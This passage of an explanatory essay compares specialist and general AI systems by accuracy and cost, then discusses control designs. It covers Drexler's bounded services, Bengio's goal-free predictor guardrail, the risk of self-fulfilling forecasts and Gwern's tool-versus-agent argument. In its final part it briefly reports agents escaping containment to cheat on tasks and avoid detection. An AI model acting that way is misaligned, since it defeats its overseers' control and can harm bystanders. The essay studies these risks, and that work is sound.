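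Specialists have remained competitive at writing formal proofs. Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) shows Aristotle, a system built to produce Lean proofs, leading a test by the MathArena project in April with 17.07%. Only six models had taken the test, and general models have improved a great deal since then, so Aristotle may no longer lead.

Lean is a single-purpose tool that has checked several of the best-known AI proofs of 2026. It can't suggest a method or judge whether a theorem is interesting. A person also still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. But because Lean's core is small and only checks proofs, a mathematician can trust a proof of thousands of lines without trusting the model that wrote it.

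### Proteins, weather and robots

In protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, the strong systems are specialists, and general language models are barely competitive. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. At the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test on structures that laboratories had not yet published, its median accuracy score was 92.4 out of 100. GraphCast, a weather model DeepMind presented in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather records and was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. A general agent that needs a protein's shape or a ten-day forecast would normally run such a program or look up its output.

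Both fields have a large, consistent archive of data in a format that rarely appears in ordinary text. The systems' developers could also design the network around the problem, for instance by representing the atmosphere as a mesh over the globe.

Breadth can help within a single field. AlphaFold 3 (2024) handles proteins together with DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules, and it predicted many of their interactions more accurately than earlier tools built for one type of interaction. Microsoft's Aurora (2025) was trained on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data. After fine-tuning, it beat operational forecasts of air quality, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. Both systems are more general than the tools they beat, though still specialized compared with a chatbot.

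Robotics has the opposite problem. Data for any one task are scarce because somebody usually has to guide the robot through each demonstration by hand. In 2025 the Toyota Research Institute compared robots that learned one task from scratch with robots that first learned from about 1,700 hours of recordings of many tasks. Both used the same type of network. The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The real-robot trials were run in random order, and the evaluators didn't know which system they were watching.

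After fine-tuning on a given task, the broadly trained robots succeeded more often than the specialists and coped better with changed conditions. In some cases they needed only a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task. Without fine-tuning, their results were mixed, so the best results came from generalists that had been turned into specialists. Because the specialists and generalists used the same network design, this is better evidence for transfer than any of the comparisons between commercial products.

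### Conditions that favour each side

| Condition | Usually ahead | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data unlike ordinary text and pictures | Whichever system learned from them | Biological sequences, weather |
| Fixed rules and a fast, exact simulator | Specialist | Chess |
| An exact checker, but solutions that may draw on any subject | Generalist | Research mathematics |
| Few examples of the task, many of related ones | Generalist, after fine-tuning | Robots |
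| A need to match a data set's exact statistics | Specialist | Generated building records |
| Questions in ordinary language | Unsettled | Medicine |

Knowing that a task's results can be checked exactly isn't enough to predict whether a specialist or a generalist will do better. Results in both chess and mathematics can be checked this way, so either kind of system can practise without limit. That practice can cover nearly everything a chess program will need, but practising on old mathematics problems doesn't supply the idea that the next one requires, so a system that already knows many subjects has an advantage in mathematics.

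Size is the hardest factor to separate from the others. The general models in the medical and scientific tests are probably much larger than most of the specialised models they were compared with, and their developers spent far more on training them. The designer of a specialised model could always copy a general model of the same size, so when a specialised model does worse, it is because its makers had less computing power, less data or a weaker model to start from. This is a practical disadvantage, and perhaps a lasting one, but it doesn't mean that narrowness made the system worse.

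A large enough advantage in data can outweigh model size, as it did in chess. Whether a medical company can build a similar advantage depends on how much data it has that general developers lack. General developers can also license guidelines and journal articles, which are written in ordinary language, but they would find it harder to match years of linked patient records.

Both situations occur in the office building. Its meters have recorded years of readings in one format, and a small forecaster trained on them may well beat a general model at predicting tomorrow's heat demand. There is no similar archive for a tenant's complaint about a smell near the lifts, and handling it may require some knowledge of plumbing, cleaning products and the lease.

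## What each kind of system is worth

A small forecaster may not be worth building even if it predicts heat demand better than a general model. It is valuable because it is fast and predictable and each decision costs little. An engineer can also easily test it on every day of the past ten winters and check every answer. A general model is worth more when the work keeps changing. A building's owner can ask it about a tariff today and a lease tomorrow without paying for a new system. It may also cope with faults too rare to appear in the building's records.

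### How many calls pay for a specialist

The prices in this example are illustrative. A specialist costs $200,000 to build and $0.0005 per call, where a call is one request and its answer. A general model costs nothing to build and $0.01 per call. The specialist becomes cheaper overall after

200,000 / (0.01 − 0.0005) ≈ 21 million calls.

An office that wants a forecast every hour makes 8,760 calls a year, so it would take about 2,400 years to make 21 million calls. A company that serves 10,000 such offices would reach that number in about 88 days.

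One cent is a realistic price for a short call. According to the trade blog SaaStr, Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so a call that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 costs one cent. The same call would cost $0.0032 with Grok 4.5, which would move the break-even point to 74 million calls, and $0.02 with Claude Fable 5, which would move it to 10 million. In a payroll test by the software company Rippling, Grok 4.5 and Opus 5 processed almost the same number of tokens per task, but the bill was $791 for Grok and $2,509 for Opus. A cheaper general model is therefore worth trying before building a specialist.

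Specialists also need upkeep. If retraining and testing cost $50,000 a year, a specialist needs 5.3 million calls a year just to cover that. At 10 million calls a year, repaying the cost of building it would take 4.4 years, instead of 2.1 without upkeep. By then a new general model might be cheaper or better.

But few developers need to start from scratch. Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026) describes specialised systems, such as one that assigns invoices to accounts, as adaptations of general models rather than rivals to them. If adapting a general model cost $20,000 instead of $200,000, and the price per call stayed the same, the break-even point, ignoring upkeep, would fall to 2.1 million calls.

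### What mistakes do to the calculation

So far the two systems have been equally accurate. If they aren't, the specialist's saving per call is

0.0095 − (specialist's error rate − general model's error rate) × cost of an error.

| Specialist's error rate | Cost of an error | Saving per call | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the general model's | Any | $0.0095 | 21 million calls |
| 1 percentage point higher | $0.50 | $0.0045 | 44 million calls |
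| 1 percentage point higher | $1 | −$0.0005 | Never |
| 1 percentage point lower | $1 | $0.0195 | 10 million calls |

When an error costs $1, a difference of one percentage point in error rate is enough to change which system is cheaper overall. When an error costs $200, as a wrong action did in the earlier example about asking for help, one extra error in 21,000 calls cancels the saving.

Differences that small are very hard to measure. If both systems make mistakes about 1% of the time, a test would need roughly 70 million calls to each system to have a good chance of detecting the difference. For expensive decisions, the price per call hardly matters, and the buyer often can't know which system is cheaper overall. It may then make more sense to spend money on catching errors than on comparing models.

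### Measured value

Some of the best evidence on the value of narrow systems comes from recommendations. In 2015 two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, estimated in a peer-reviewed journal that personalisation and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mainly by keeping subscribers who would otherwise have cancelled. In 2025 Kevin Zielnicki and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix just recommended whatever is popular, and by 4% if it switched to an older method of personalisation. Most of the value of a narrow learner may therefore come from fairly simple methods.

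Owners can meter the savings from industrial control. In 2022, researchers at Google and DeepMind reported that a learned cooling controller saved about 9% and 13% of the energy in tests at two commercial sites. At the lower rate, a site that spends $1 million a year on cooling would save $90,000 a year, enough to repay a $200,000 controller in just over two years. Both sites were working facilities, but two sites are too few to predict the savings at another.

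The AlphaFold database is probably worth a great deal, but it has no revenue to measure because anyone can download its predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins for free. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, estimated in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of that gap may exist because productive laboratories adopted the program sooner.

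The largest figure for general models is the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Benjamin Todd (2026) put at $100 billion by July 2026 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Annualised revenue scales recent income up to a full year, so it is a rate rather than money already received. It also measures what customers pay, which may be much more or less than what they gain.

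*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, a programming assistant. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about three and a half months. The AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. One engineer, with support from a team, drove most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. A team of five might cost $1 million a year, so GitHub probably saved a lot, even counting salaries on top of the AI bill. Nobody would have built a narrow system just for this job, because it would have had no use afterwards.

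Successes like this may not be typical. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (World Economic Forum, August 2026), Teo cites a study in which only about one AI pilot project in 20 produced rapid revenue gains, though Teo notes that others dispute the exact figure. The study's explanation was that the tools fitted badly into the work they were supposed to change, and a stronger model won't necessarily fix that.

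### The supplier-invoice test

Teo and a co-author at MIT tested whether paying for a stronger model helps. They worked with a company that processes over $75 billion of supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors, resolves them if it can, and otherwise writes a summary and a recommendation for a person. They ran the system on the same 44 invoices with four combinations of models.

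| Combination | Resolved without a person |
|---|---|
| Strongest reasoning model, premium document reader | 91% (40 of 44) |
| Budget models | 95% (42 of 44) |
| Mid-priced models | 100% (44 of 44) |
| Strongest reasoning model, cheaper document reader | Not reported |

Every failure occurred when the agent had to decide whether two invoices were duplicates, a task that required weighing five competing rules at once. Teo attributes the failures to the strongest model reasoning too much and hedging on borderline cases that a simpler model flagged.

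The sample is too small to establish that the premium models were worse. If the premium and mid-priced combinations were equally reliable, four failures would all come from the same combination an eighth of the time. Teo also says the result isn't a final ranking. But the test gives a buyer good reason to doubt that the most expensive option is automatically the safest, since the premium combination cost more and showed no benefit.

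The fourth combination was meant to save money on reading documents. It used about 68% more computation per invoice than the same agent with the premium reader, because the agent first had to clean up messier text. In a separate comparison, the researchers added a supervisor that could send work back for another attempt. This made the system slower and used more computation, but resolved no additional invoices.

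All the test invoices had clearly defined errors, and Teo thinks a second attempt might help with ambiguous ones. Much of the remaining value is also in the ambiguous invoices. One of the company's regional divisions already processes 97% of its invoices without a person, while another processes 67%. The obstacles include suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that existing systems can't handle. A general model may be worth its price on such cases even if it adds nothing on the easy ones, but this test didn't measure that.

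### The case for many small models

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that most calls inside an agent don't need a large model. An agent typically uses its model for the same few narrow tasks over and over, such as extracting a date or filling in a form for another program. They count models with fewer than about 10 billion weights as small, and estimate that one with 7 billion is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

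They also describe how a company could switch gradually:

1. Record the calls that the agent makes to its large model, and remove private data.
2. Group similar calls to find the tasks that recur.
3. Fine-tune a small model for each task, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 of the recorded examples.
4. Replace the large model on those tasks, and retrain as the work changes.

The large model can remain available for hard cases, as *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends. If the $0.0005 specialist passes one call in ten to the $0.01 general model, the average cost is $0.0005 + 0.1 × $0.01 = $0.0015 per call, 85% less than sending every call to the general model. Accuracy improves only if the specialist passes on calls it would have got wrong. If it passed on calls at random, the general model would receive only a tenth of the calls the specialist would have got wrong.

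In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the large model with a small general model that would split up each request and send the parts to specialist models, for instance in law and biochemistry. The specialists would learn from structured descriptions of their fields, such as maps of how facts relate or formal rules of logic, because Belova and colleagues think ordinary text teaches deep reasoning poorly outside mathematics and programming. Based on the design, they expect each answer to take far less energy, since only the relevant specialists would run. The general model would still need to know enough about each field to divide requests correctly.

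The computation needed to run large models has also fallen in the same way. For each token, a mixture of experts such as Qwen3-235B uses only about three times as many weights as a 7-billion-weight model. The small model's advantage in computation over such a model is much smaller than the 10 to 30 times that Belcak and colleagues estimate.

Running many specialists adds the costs of idle chips and upkeep. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and can answer 4,000 calls in that time. Each call costs $0.0005 if the chip is fully busy. If the specialist receives only 200 calls an hour, each one costs $0.01, the same as a call to the general model. A company that sells access to one general model can keep its chips busier by combining requests from thousands of customers. At $50,000 a year each, upkeep for 50 specialists costs $2.5 million, which would pay for 250 million calls to the general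 model.

Belcak and colleagues accept that these are serious objections and say "the jury is still out", though they expect better scheduling and cheaper infrastructure to favour small models. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that customers haven't abandoned large models since then, but this evidence isn't conclusive, because both companies also sell smaller models and a business that runs free small models on its own computers pays neither company. The invoice test supports trying cheaper models, but its expensive mistake with the document reader is a reason to test the whole chain after every replacement.

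### A collection of bounded services

Safety is another argument for separate systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that society can have general capability without building one general agent. He imagines a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a pump. The collection is general because it includes services that develop new ones. If the office owner needed to predict wear in the lift cables and no service could do it, a development service would build and test one that could.

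This arrangement would give people more ways to keep control. They could test each part separately, limit the information it receives and stop it from changing itself. They could also have different systems check each other's work. If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But the second checker adds nothing if it is a copy of the first and misses the same plans. Drexler therefore strongly emphasizes diversity among the systems.

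He concludes that self-improving general agents "offer no compelling value", because services could do everything people want from such agents. But he expects someone to build them anyway unless others actively prevent it. He also warns that services could help criminals, and that a group of connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Much of today's practice fits Drexler's description. Developers train a model centrally, freeze it and distribute copies, and they use AI to help develop the next one. Teo's invoice system has separate steps, keeps a record of its reasoning and hands difficult cases to people. Drexler was less accurate about where breadth would come from. He thought packing general ability into one agent would add complexity for little reward. But large language models learned a wide range of skills in one network, and developers found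 that fairly simple scaffolding could turn such a network into a general agent.

His safety argument still partly holds, because a service can have a bounded job even if the model inside it is general. But permissions and checks around the model then set the boundary, rather than the model's lack of knowledge, so the boundary is weaker, as it is for a fine-tuned specialist.

### A predictor with no goals

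*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals. It would explain observations and give probabilities for answers, without trying to bring anything about. Scientists could use it for research, and it could check the actions that agents propose. The paper also lists ways to make an agent less dangerous, including narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions and letting it plan only a short time ahead.

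A predictor can have hidden goals if its training rewards the effects of its predictions. Suppose a heat-demand forecaster is rewarded when its forecast for a real building comes true. It could learn to forecast high demand, because the manager will then run the boiler harder and make the forecast correct. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid this incentive by training only on fixed data, so nothing the predictor causes after release can affect its training. They also record most text as somebody's claim, so a landlord's statement that the boiler is safe counts as evidence about the boiler, not as a fact the predictor should repeat.

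To act as a guardrail, the predictor compares the odds of harm if an agent acts with the odds if it does nothing. It blocks the action if

log(odds of harm with the action) − log(odds of harm without it) > *α*,

where *α* is a limit that people set. If switching off the heating overnight raises the chance of a burst pipe from 0.1% to 2%, the difference is 3.0. A limit of 1, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 2.7, would block it.

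Bengio's team proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such coordinated errors are rare among the networks that training could start from, and that training doesn't favour them by accident. The team gives reasons to expect these assumptions to hold, but hasn't shown that they do for a real large network.

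The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data or too little computation, or deliberate misuse by people. If the data contain nothing about frozen pipes, an honest predictor could still approve the plan. The method for labelling claims exists only as a list of requirements. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The idea therefore cannot yet be tested in deployment.

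### The pressure to let systems act

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by Gwern Branwen, gives the best-known reason to expect systems that act on their own to outcompete systems that only advise. A person who approves each decision limits the speed of the whole process. If the person's part takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. The person may eventually make the results worse, too. In chess between teams that each combine people and computers, Gwern dates this change to around 2007, when human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

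The value of letting a system act without approval depends on the job. If an adviser diagnoses a failed boiler at midnight and the manager doesn't wake up for eight hours, an agent that acts immediately could prevent frozen pipes. If the job is setting tomorrow's heating schedule, skipping the manager's approval gains almost nothing because there is plenty of time to get it.

Gwern's second argument is that the ability to act makes a system better at learning and answering questions. An agent can switch the boiler off for ten minutes to find out how quickly the rooms cool, while a passive forecaster has to wait for its records to show this. An agent can also choose what to read, when to use a calculator and how long to think. Gwern argues that the best agent can't be worse than the best adviser, since an agent could always limit itself to giving answers. He acknowledges that this assumes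 the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The comparison also leaves out harm to anyone else.

The economic prediction has held up well. Leading developers have turned their chatbots into agents, and customers such as GitHub use them for work that people used to do. But human help is still valuable, as the earlier figures on long tasks at OpenAI showed.

The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models got most of their broad knowledge by predicting fixed text, without taking any actions, although reinforcement learning later made them much better at reasoning and using tools. AlphaFold also remains extremely useful even though it only provides information, because that is what a biologist who asks for a protein's shape wants.

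A guardrail like Bengio's could avoid some of this competition, because a company could add it to an agent instead of choosing between the two. If a check takes a second, it barely slows the agent. The harder problem is whether the company has a reason to pay for the guardrail. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Such incidents can harm people who never chose to use the agent, as in the Australian Medicare breach.

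A buyer's break-even calculation leaves out damage to other people. Suppose an agent saves its owner $10 per job, but one job in 10,000 causes $200,000 of such damage. The expected damage is $20 per job, so the agent destroys more value than it creates, yet the owner still profits by $10 per job. If the law made the owner pay for the damage, a guardrail that prevented nine tenths of it would be worth up to $18 per job to the owner.
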